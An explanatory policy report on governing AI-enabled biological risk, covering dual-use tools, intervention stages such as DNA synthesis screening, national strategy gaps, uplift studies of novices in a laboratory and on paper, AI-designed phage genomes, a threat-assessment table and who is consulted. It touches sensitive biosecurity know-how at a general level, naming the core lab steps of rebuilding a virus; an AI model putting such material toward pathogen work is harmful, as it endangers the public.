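# Governing AI-enabled biological risk: national strategies and who takes part

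## What AI-enabled biological risk is and who governs it

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that AI helps someone cause serious biological harm, on purpose or by accident. Policy on it is recent. In 2023 the White House called for evaluations of whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to develop, and the European Union, China and the United Kingdom have since taken their own measures.

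Biological danger is much older than AI. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on US policy, sort it into natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate misuse. COVID-19, whose origin scientists still dispute, caused at least 7 million reported deaths. Anthrax spores that escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 64 people, and the anthrax attacks of 2001 in the United States killed five. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn against assuming that the risk was zero before AI. Governments need to know how much AI adds to the existing danger, and uplift studies, which compare people working with AI to people working without it, have had mixed results.

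### Dual-use, biosecurity and biosafety

AI-enabled biological risk is hard to govern mainly because most of what AI does in biology is useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, and its predictions for more than 200 million proteins are in an open database. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, points out that these structures help people design vaccines but could also help someone make a harmful biological agent worse. Specialists call technology with both beneficial and harmful uses dual-use. A government can't ban dual-use work without losing the vaccines, so its rules have to distinguish between users, purposes or how dangerous particular capabilities are.

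Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, use "biosecurity" for measures against the deliberate or unauthorised making, taking or release of dangerous agents, and "biosafety" for measures against accidental exposure or release in legitimate work. For example, locking a freezer to prevent theft is biosecurity, while training technicians not to spill its contents is biosafety.

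Biosafety and biosecurity overlap in laboratory practice. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, in GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, note that tracking dangerous materials makes theft harder and also means that only trained people handle them. They think policy on AI and biology has concentrated too much on malice. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and some of them will be "gray zone" actors, the paper's term for hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers who mean no harm but work at the edge of the usual protocols or outside them. A strategy aimed only at malicious actors will miss them. Comparisons of national strategies also need to account for what each government means by biosecurity, since some countries have broadened the term to include public health more generally.

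### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of task, including biology. A teacher might ask it to explain to twelve-year-olds how a vaccine works. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. For example, a drug researcher gives AlphaFold the sequence of a protein and gets back its likely shape, which shows where a medicine might bind.

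Different controls suit chatbots and specialised biological tools. A chatbot takes requests in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to decline some of them. Most tools that work on sequences don't take such requests. Chan and colleagues argue that these models cannot identify what a user intends and therefore cannot refuse, so safety depends on outside measures such as the choice of training data, limits on access and checks on outputs. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in 2025 feared that chatbots would spread know-how to many more people, while specialised tools would expand what already skilled people could attempt.

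The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries in an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. It examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit in Washington, estimates that fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. A government that talks only to the large AI companies will therefore miss most of the people who build these tools.

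The boundary between language models and biological tools is getting blurrier because AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, can run biological tools on a user's behalf. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test language models together with their tools, since a model may be more capable with tools than without them.

### Where policy can act

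Governments can step in at several points between an idea and an outbreak. Authors divide these points up in slightly different ways, but four stages are enough here: the AI model and its data, the purchase of materials, the laboratory, and detection and response after a release.

A government can require developers to test models for dangerous biological capabilities before release, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend for the United States. Developers can also filter the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, although Chan and colleagues judge that filtering alone is not enough. Safeguards at the model stage all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy and run it, and the company can no longer monitor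 its use or withdraw it.

A digital design can't cause harm until someone makes it physically, which usually means buying synthetic DNA. Governments can regulate this step through synthesis screening, in which the supplier checks the customer and the sequence before filling the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the White House on 5 November 2026 told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers that screen orders this way.

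Governments often have their most direct control in the laboratory, because they pay for much of the work there. A US policy of July 2026 bars federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. It covers laboratory work that grew out of computer modelling. Sudarshan and Hersman propose adding containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human involvement. These standards would include conditions under which the machines must stop and wait for a person.

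The last stage matters if all the earlier ones have failed. Governments can pay for routine wastewater testing, which may reveal a circulating pathogen before hospitals notice it. This helps whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so the money is not wasted if the AI threat turns out smaller than feared. However, monitoring can produce false alarms. BioWatch, a US programme meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities, often raised them over microbes that occur there naturally, which reduced officials' trust in it.

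Nobody in this literature thinks intervening at one stage is enough. "No single intervention is going to be bulletproof," Steph Guerra, the lead author of a strategy with nine measures, said on RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought the most practical measures at present lay outside the AI model, at points such as DNA orders. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want governments to work for global guardrails on AI-enabled biotechnology but to stay sceptical about how well they will work, which is why so much of their report concerns detection and recovery. The choice of stage also determines which countries can act. Few governments have a leading AI company within their jurisdiction, but many more license laboratories, and nearly all run some kind of public-health service.

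### Two strategies and the gap between them

A national strategy is a government's published statement of aims, measures and responsibilities. A biosecurity strategy starts with disease and sets out how to prevent, detect and survive an outbreak, whatever the cause. It tends to belong to the ministries of health, defence, agriculture or the interior. An AI strategy, which starts with a technology, usually covers investment, skills and industry as well as safety, and probably belongs to a ministry for the economy or digital affairs. The ministries on each side can do their own jobs competently and still assume that the other side is dealing with biological AI tools.

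Chaudhry writes that the convergence of AI and biotechnology "falls between regulatory silos", because biosecurity law deals with pathogens and physical materials while AI governance is still taking shape. He asks who should regulate an AI system that can design DNA. It belongs under export control if it resembles a munition, but another office would be responsible if it is a software product or a public-health matter.

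The Congressional Research Service found that the United States has no single federal law governing biosafety and biosecurity, and no federal statute giving broad powers to regulate AI. The screening policy of November 2026 places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools. The research policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. Someone who only builds a biological design tool may well have no duties under either policy.

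Other jurisdictions divide the subject differently. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). A threshold based on computing power may miss a small specialised tool that is quite capable in biology. China has a 2021 Biosecurity Law and separate rules for AI, but an AI risk classification ranks applications that design pathogens as "major" or "especially major", so separate laws don't have to leave a gap. The gap is clear in many other countries. NTI's *Risky Business* assessed 141 countries that it places in the Global South and found that 27% had a national AI strategy, none of which addressed biosecurity.

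### The actors

Governments make the law and fund much of the research. Some also run a government AI institute that tests advanced models, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute and the US with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies build the general-purpose models and, where no law binds them, decide under their own frontier safety frameworks which capabilities trigger which safeguards. DNA suppliers can refuse orders, and some belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Scientists build many of the biological AI tools, use most of them, and supply the expertise that all the other groups rely on. Foundations and think tanks fund studies and hold meetings. For example, the Future of Life Institute funded and co-hosted the Federation of American Scientists' meeting. International bodies give states a place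 to agree on common rules, most importantly under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection body.

Chan and colleagues identify what each kind of actor controls and find a weakness at every point. In their table, model developers control the training data and the weights, and synthesis companies control orders. Regulators are responsible for legal enforcement but have no binding way to verify what the others do.

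In practice, the roles of government and industry overlap. In October 2026 the British government announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a new body to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with backing of up to £300 million. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, £100 million is public money and up to £200 million is committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies are thus the largest backers of an organisation set up partly in response to concerns that include their own models. This may be sensible, since they have the models and the engineers, but it makes it harder to treat industry as a separate party in governance.

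### Four levels of taking part

Reports on this subject often describe a wide range of people as "engaged", which can mean almost any level of involvement. It helps to separate four levels: being informed, being consulted, helping to draft, and having a vote or veto.

Being informed means learning what others have found or decided, and some people may be told more than others. For example, several experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting proposed publishing general findings about AI and biology while sending sensitive details to selected people through protected channels.

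Being consulted has some value, but it doesn't give experts control of the text, and others are free to ignore their views. More than 50 experts attended that meeting, in Washington in June 2025. The Federation then compiled a list of policy options from the discussions and its own later analysis, and stated that participants should not be assumed to endorse them. About 25 experts attended a workshop in Paris the same year, which RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes as a way to assess expert perspectives.

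People who help draft a report do have some control over what it says. The acknowledgements in *Deterrence by Resilience* are unusually clear about who did so. They thank the scholars, officials and company executives whom the team consulted, then name those who wrote parts of the report, including Ashish Jha on detection and Beth Cameron on attribution (establishing where an outbreak came from). Graduate students also drafted parts of it, and may have influenced the report more than executives who were only interviewed.

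A vote or veto is the power to adopt a measure or stop it. Earlier in 2026 a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers published an open letter asking Congress to require screening of DNA orders, but only members of Congress could vote on it. AI companies do hold something close to a veto, though no legislature gave it to them, when a safeguard exists only because their own framework calls for it. They can weaken or drop such a safeguard without anyone else's consent.

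### Absent or excluded

Someone is absent from a process if they are not there, for whatever reason, and excluded if a person with the power to let them in kept them out, including by deliberately not inviting them. A list of participants is enough to show that someone was absent, but showing that they were excluded takes evidence of a choice, such as a rejected request to attend or a requirement for a security clearance that outsiders cannot get.

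The Federation of American Scientists lists two Congressional offices and a US commission among the participants in the Washington meeting, but no foreign government. Their absence is unsurprising at an event about American policy, and it is not evidence that anyone shut foreigners out. The protected channels proposed at the meeting would be deliberate exclusion, though probably justified, because circulating the details widely could itself do harm.

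Absence can harm the people concerned as much as exclusion does. A health ministry with no official who follows AI will miss a consultation that was open to all, even though nobody treated it unfairly. Money, staff and earlier notice would help that ministry. They would not help a government excluded by a membership rule, which can take part only if the rule changes.

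## Judging how large the risk is

Nobody can directly measure how much AI adds to the existing danger, because that would mean watching people attempt biological attacks. Researchers instead question AI models, run trials in which people attempt safe versions of the relevant tasks, test what biological AI tools can design, and ask forecasters for probabilities. The results of these methods look inconsistent, mostly because researchers are using them to study different questions.

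### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Each test covers only a small part of the risk. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio, which builds such tests, explains that each evaluation is meant to measure one specific capability, and that covering a single route to an attack takes a suite of them.

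Researchers can repeat a benchmark quickly on each new model, and for some time the results were reassuring, because a model that did worse than experts probably had little to offer someone planning harm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this reasoning fails now that models beat experts on most of these tests. A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, because it shows that a model can correctly answer questions written by experts, whereas an untrained person may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

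### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether untrained people could turn a model's answers into laboratory results. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

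The tasks modelled how a laboratory rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

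The AI group looks better in the detailed results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were less helpful for assembling DNA. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

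### Why the null result leaves room for an effect

Only nine people in the trial finished the core sequence. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, its completion rate would have been 9.1%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So although the trial found no significant difference, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

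Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, many more than did. They calculate that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. Doubling the odds from a base of 6.6% would give a completion rate of about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77.

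To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They added this analysis because the planned one had turned out too weak. Post-hoc analyses like this give researchers more freedom to find a pattern, so the estimate is a best guess rather than a confirmed finding.

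The statistical model that gives the 1.42 puts the ratio for completing the whole core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would wrongly suggest that the sequence is almost three times as likely to succeed. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about 9% of novices finishing, or about 15% at the top of the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems fair.

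Participants in the trial had an easier job than an attacker would, because they had a working laboratory and all the materials, and the researchers separated the tasks and simplified some of them. But other differences from real life may make the risk look too small. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, warns that such studies may understate what a model can do in the world, because people are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around it.

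The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Developers have released several generations since, so officials can use the trial as a baseline but should not cite it as evidence about current models.

### The 4.16 figure

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect with models from about the same period. Novices who worked on computer-based biology problems with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long task each.

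The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so reading the figure as a plain multiple exaggerates the effect. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. People with AI therefore gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers, but still got more than four-fifths wrong. The 1.42 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates, so the two figures are on different scales.

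The more important difference is that Zhang and colleagues' participants only had to find the correct answer, while participants in the laboratory also had to carry out the work. Someone who has read a perfect explanation of how to keep cells alive can still contaminate them. Both results could easily be true of the same models. AI helped novices a lot with finding information and solving problems on paper, but much less, if at all, with finishing the physical work.

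In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study allowed novices ample time. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants given the paper only had to read it and no longer had to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's value to novices is in finding the right source, which is less useful to anyone who already knows the literature.

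Two other findings by Zhang and colleagues are more worrying. On many of the question sets, the models did better alone than novices did with them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. And 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a lack of reported difficulty is not a test of the safeguards, but the finding is a reason not to assume that they work.

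### New designs and known viruses

Both studies concerned general-purpose models. The most striking evidence about biological AI tools comes from an experiment that King and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They used the DNA models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, starting from a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174. In laboratory tests, 16 of the designs produced working phages, and Chan and colleagues describe their sequences as substantially novel. Earlier models had designed single proteins or genes, so designing a whole working virus was a step forward.

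According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers reported that Evo 2's sequences poorly reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes, including the arrangement of the regions that control genes. Black and colleagues found that the model's viable phage genomes are evolutionarily close to known sequences, so they look more like skilled variations than inventions. This is only partly reassuring, because a close relative of a dangerous virus could also be dangerous.

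Designing a phage is also far short of designing a human pathogen. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's structure, designing a gene, writing a genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as separate achievements. They know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it worked. Such a pathogen would probably need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread between people and to escape their immune systems. A national assessment can report the phage result as a sign of how the tools are developing, without treating it as evidence that a weapon is imminent.

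Estimates of the risk depend heavily on which kind of AI system is assessed, as two American reports from 2025 show. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined biological AI tools and judged that they could not yet design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data to train them didn't exist. A RAND paper on chatbots argued, according to a summary by Chan and colleagues, that assessors overrate the practical skill the work requires and that existing models could already guide a user accurately through recreating a known virus.

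The two conclusions are compatible, because designing a new virus and rebuilding a known one are different tasks. But the conclusions support different policies. If the danger lies mainly in new designs, a government has some time and can leave most research open while it watches for datasets that would increase the risk. If chatbots can guide people through established procedures, safeguards on general-purpose models are urgent.

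Later results slightly weaken the conclusions of both reports. The phage genomes somewhat undercut the Academies' reassurance, although Evo generated them from a known template. The laboratory trial suggests that accurate guidance is less useful to a novice than the RAND paper implies.

### Sceptics and alarmed experts

Sceptics can point to several studies that found little benefit from using AI. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant improvement over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which teams with AI produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams without it. The sceptics' main explanation is that even a model trained on every protocol cannot give people tacit knowledge, the skill they pick up through practice and cannot easily write down.

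The laboratory trial supports them, and fewer participants finished than the median forecaster had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 forecasters, whose median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best, but a government that asks only virologists for probabilities may well get numbers that are too high.

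People who think the risk is large can cite the same trial. More than half of the novices who had only the internet kept cells alive, although this depends on sterile technique, which specialists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues accept that this result challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge makes the task difficult. Five people also completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks with neither a teacher nor AI. If practical skill is less of a barrier than specialists thought, then knowledge, which is what AI supplies best, matters more.

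Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly, and one in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with the help of an AI system. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, an initial assessment for RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) call for targeted testing of what AI agents can design. A trial in which people type questions into a chatbot and then do everything by hand doesn't test any of these uses of AI.

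The disagreement is therefore about how much of the remaining barrier is manual skill, and how soon automation will remove the need for that skill for people outside well-equipped laboratories. The trial is good evidence on the first question as of 2025, but there is very little evidence on the second.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of those, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of first-round answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

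The 0.2% figure is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it still shows why a small probability can justify spending money. A 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion in a given year is an expected loss of $2 billion for that year. The forecast covers every outbreak that people cause, with or without AI, so it is a stronger argument for general preparedness than for any particular rule for AI models.

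### A worked threat assessment

A single figure for "the risk from AI" would be of little use to an official briefing ministers, because AI helps different people in different ways. For each type of actor, the official can ask what that actor could do without AI, what stops them from doing more, and whether AI removes that obstacle. The table applies these questions to the evidence so far. It separates lone people with scientific training from those without, because Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more from AI than novices.

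| Actor | What AI changes | What still holds them back | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person without training | Much better answers on paper, and a quicker start in the laboratory. Probably a modest gain in practical success with mid-2025 models. | Practical skill, equipment and materials | Moderate for 2025 models, from Hong and colleagues' trial and Zhang and colleagues' study. Low for current models. |
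| Lone person with some scientific training | Help outside their own field, and with problems that would otherwise stop them. They can ask better questions and catch more errors. | Equipment, materials and time | Low. The case rests more on reasoning than on trials. |
| Organised group | Information that members can act on, because they can pool skills and facilities. | Keeping the work secret, and finding people with the right skills | Low. Neither the trial nor the computer-based study tested teams. |
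| State | A small relative gain, since its experts are already capable. In absolute terms even this could matter, given its staff, private data and automated laboratories. | Fewer technical limits than other actors | Very low. Any relevant programme would be secret. |

The evidence is strongest for the least capable actors and weakens as capability rises. According to METR, this is partly because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. "Low" in the last column therefore means that nobody has studied the question properly, and ministers should not read it as "safe".

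Insiders, people who already work in a legitimate laboratory, don't fit neatly into any row. Chan and colleagues treat them as a distinct risk because they can get past the checks that stop outsiders, and this ability also makes safeguards inside the AI model less effective. In a country with several university laboratories and no AI company, insiders may deserve more of the official's attention than chatbots.

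The table also leaves out intent. A government cannot learn from these studies how many people in its territory want to cause an outbreak, and AI makes little difference if nobody does. The official has to get that information from the police and intelligence services and combine it with the table. A country that knows of an organised group interested in biological weapons should rank that group first, even though the evidence on how much AI would help it is weak.

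The assessment should carry a date and list the results that would change it. As a starting point, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, and the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A government could decide now what it would do after such a result, much as AI companies set capability thresholds for their own models. METR would like such a trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, so a government AI institute, or a few governments together, could afford the next. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent safeguards probably took months to build.

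## Choosing whom to consult

After finishing a threat assessment, an official has to decide whom to consult about the response. No single profession knows enough to advise alone. A virologist, for example, can judge how often a laboratory procedure fails but can't know whether anyone in the country is planning to try it. The table lists nine fields that a strategy on AI-enabled biological risk draws on, with a question that people in each could answer.

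| Field | A question for people who know it |
|---|---|
| Bench virology | Which steps defeat people in practice, even with good instructions? |
| Biological tool development | What can current tools design, and which safeguards would survive a public release? |
| AI evaluation | How much does a test score reveal about what users could do? |
| Public health | How soon would hospitals notice an outbreak, and could they cope? |
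| Intelligence | Who wants to cause one? |
| Law | Which ministry already has the power to act, and what needs a new statute? |
| DNA supply | What would checks on orders cost, and which customers would they delay? |
| Social science | Will researchers follow a rule, and will they report accidents? |
| Communities that would bear an outbreak | Which measures could people live with, and whose advice would they trust? |

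The last row includes farmers and vets as well as patients and their families. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where participants generally agreed that state weapons programmes have mainly threatened crops and livestock. Farmers and vets might therefore be the first to suffer from some attacks, and a group drawn only from human medicine could easily forget them.

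Consulting one person from each field isn't enough either, because experts in the same field disagree. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers* and found no consensus on how AI would affect their work. Those interviews date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent forecasts of outbreak risk also differ widely. A minister who asks only two experts may, largely by chance, choose two who are alarmed or two who are sceptical.

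Most gaps are probably unintentional. Organisers tend to invite people they already know, and a meeting in Washington or Paris suits people with travel budgets. The makers of biological AI tools are scattered and hard to reach. Governments also need people who work between government and the private sector, but participants at Livermore described a near absence of them.

### Whether biosecurity experts are left out

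Several former US officials think the White House now makes policy on biological threats without enough expertise. The evidence supports them, but not the broader claim that nobody consults biosecurity experts about AI. These experts have attended most of the documented meetings on the subject.

As many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a Washington Post article from August that is the main source on staffing. They coordinated the agencies involved and gave senior officials scientific advice. The team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security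 clearance, someone from RAND working part-time, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

Other parts of the government lost people too. The White House removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, lost roughly 20% of its workforce after January 2025, according to *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026).

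The four former officials who described the White House team to the Post spoke anonymously. All had worked for Biden, though three had also served under Trump. Their account fits with the Livermore workshop, where participants also said the White House had stood down from its coordinating role. The White House didn't answer the newspaper's questions about staffing, but an official said its commitment to the issue was "clear and ongoing" and called the Biden-era policy on DNA screening inadequate despite the staff devoted to it. That is a fair point about staff numbers, since 30 experts can still write a weak policy. But Trump had ordered a replacement by August 2025, and it had not appeared when the article came out a year later.

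The pandemic office is a case of exclusion, whatever the motive, because someone with power over the office had to decide to empty it. The rest of the White House team shrank amid wider cuts and reorganisations. Nothing in the former officials' account shows that anyone meant to keep biosecurity advice out, so this decline is a case of absence.

Workshops cannot make up for these losses, because people at a workshop only give advice, while White House staff help write the policy. *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (Atlantic Council, 2026), a response to the Post's report, calls for the White House to rebuild this capacity and update its national strategies. Any rebuilt capacity may not last, however. Buchanan and colleagues describe a boom-and-bust cycle of White House interest in biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations. A government that wants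 its strategy to outlast an election should probably keep some of its experts in permanent posts outside the leader's own office.

Confidential tests of AI systems also keep people out, but for different reasons. In the Paraphrase Project, a small team from Microsoft, a biosecurity non-profit and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience studied weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. The Tech (2025), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the team spent weeks with government agencies and biosecurity experts working out the safest way to share the findings. Biosecurity experts therefore helped to decide what everyone else could see, and the team deliberately withheld details that could help an attacker.

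OpenAI's recent briefings on biological risk for the White House and half a dozen agencies are harder to classify. The briefings were private, so the person who described them to the Post did so anonymously. There were plausible security reasons to meet in private, but a company may also have commercial ones. Independent experts were apparently absent, though nobody has reported that any asked to attend and were turned away.

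People without a clearance cannot see classified threat information. The security reason for this rule is usually good, but the rule causes problems even among specialists. Some participants at Livermore doubted official assessments of foreign weapons programmes because they knew of no public information to confirm them. One pointed to the State Department's reports on chemical weapons programmes, which give the public enough detail for a debate without breaching classification rules. The rule can also exclude a government's own advisers. The White House's junior fellow could not have read a classified assessment of the threats that the job involved.

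### Who attended the meetings

People from universities, companies and government attended the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in June 2025. The organisers influenced the discussion by choosing the reading as well as the guests. Participants received three papers in advance, one by an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, and two by Federation staff.

RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (May 2026) describes a smaller workshop that RAND and the organisation Helena held in Washington that January. Its 22 participants, who worked in small teams, included AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers". The Livermore workshop in March drew people from policy, the military, universities and technical jobs in the public and private sectors.

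Biosecurity experts clearly attended these meetings. The organisers describe participants by profession, and none of the descriptions includes patients, farmers or community groups. The descriptions aren't full lists, so people from these groups may have attended, but it seems unlikely that the organisers deliberately invited them.

Some of the same people also appear in several exercises. A workshop in August 2026 had eight discussion group leaders, according to its agenda (National Academy of Medicine, 2026). They included Beth Cameron, who wrote part of the Harvard report on US policy, Bruce Wittmann, who was on the Paraphrase team, and Alex John London, an author of the interview study discussed below. All three are well qualified, and organisers have good reason to invite them. But if several workshops reach the same conclusion, an official should check how many different people took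 part before treating the agreement as independent confirmation.

Participants' countries vary less than their professions. Six of the eight group leaders in August came from American institutions, one from a British university and one from Singapore. RAND's workshop in Paris in February 2025 drew participants from what RAND calls "advanced industrial economies". A wider membership is possible, even among rivals. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue with experts from 13 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, though most poorer countries were missing. The dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024.

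### The study of 130 interviews

*Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest consultation on record in this area. The team, which is not the Zhang and colleagues who tested novices on computer-based tasks, interviewed 130 people by video over ten weeks, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Two often-cited results are that 76% of interviewees called AI misuse in biology urgent and 74% wanted clearer governance standards.

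These percentages come from open-ended interviews, not a survey question. The researchers read each interview and marked whether the person had made a "substantial mention" of a theme. Engaging with a topic counted, as did supporting a view on it, so someone who explained at length why misuse was not urgent could in principle have counted towards the 76%. The researchers also invited concern by asking which risks people anticipated and which gaps they saw. It is safer to say that about three-quarters of the interviewees discussed AI misuse as a serious topic.

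Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues chose interviewees to cover a range of roles, disciplines and viewpoints. They don't explain how they found the interviewees or how many people declined. They describe the interviewees as "global leaders" but don't give their countries. All the organisations they name are American except Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A government outside the United States can use the study as evidence of what people in the American field think, but should be wary of treating it as world opinion.

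The breakdown by sector is more useful than the totals because it shows how much a consultation's result depends on who takes part.

| Sector | AI misuse is urgent | Clearer standards are needed | Current DNA screening is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (43 people) | 70% | 56% | 23% |
| Government (29) | 66% | 72% | 45% |
| Academia (41) | 83% | 85% | 59% |
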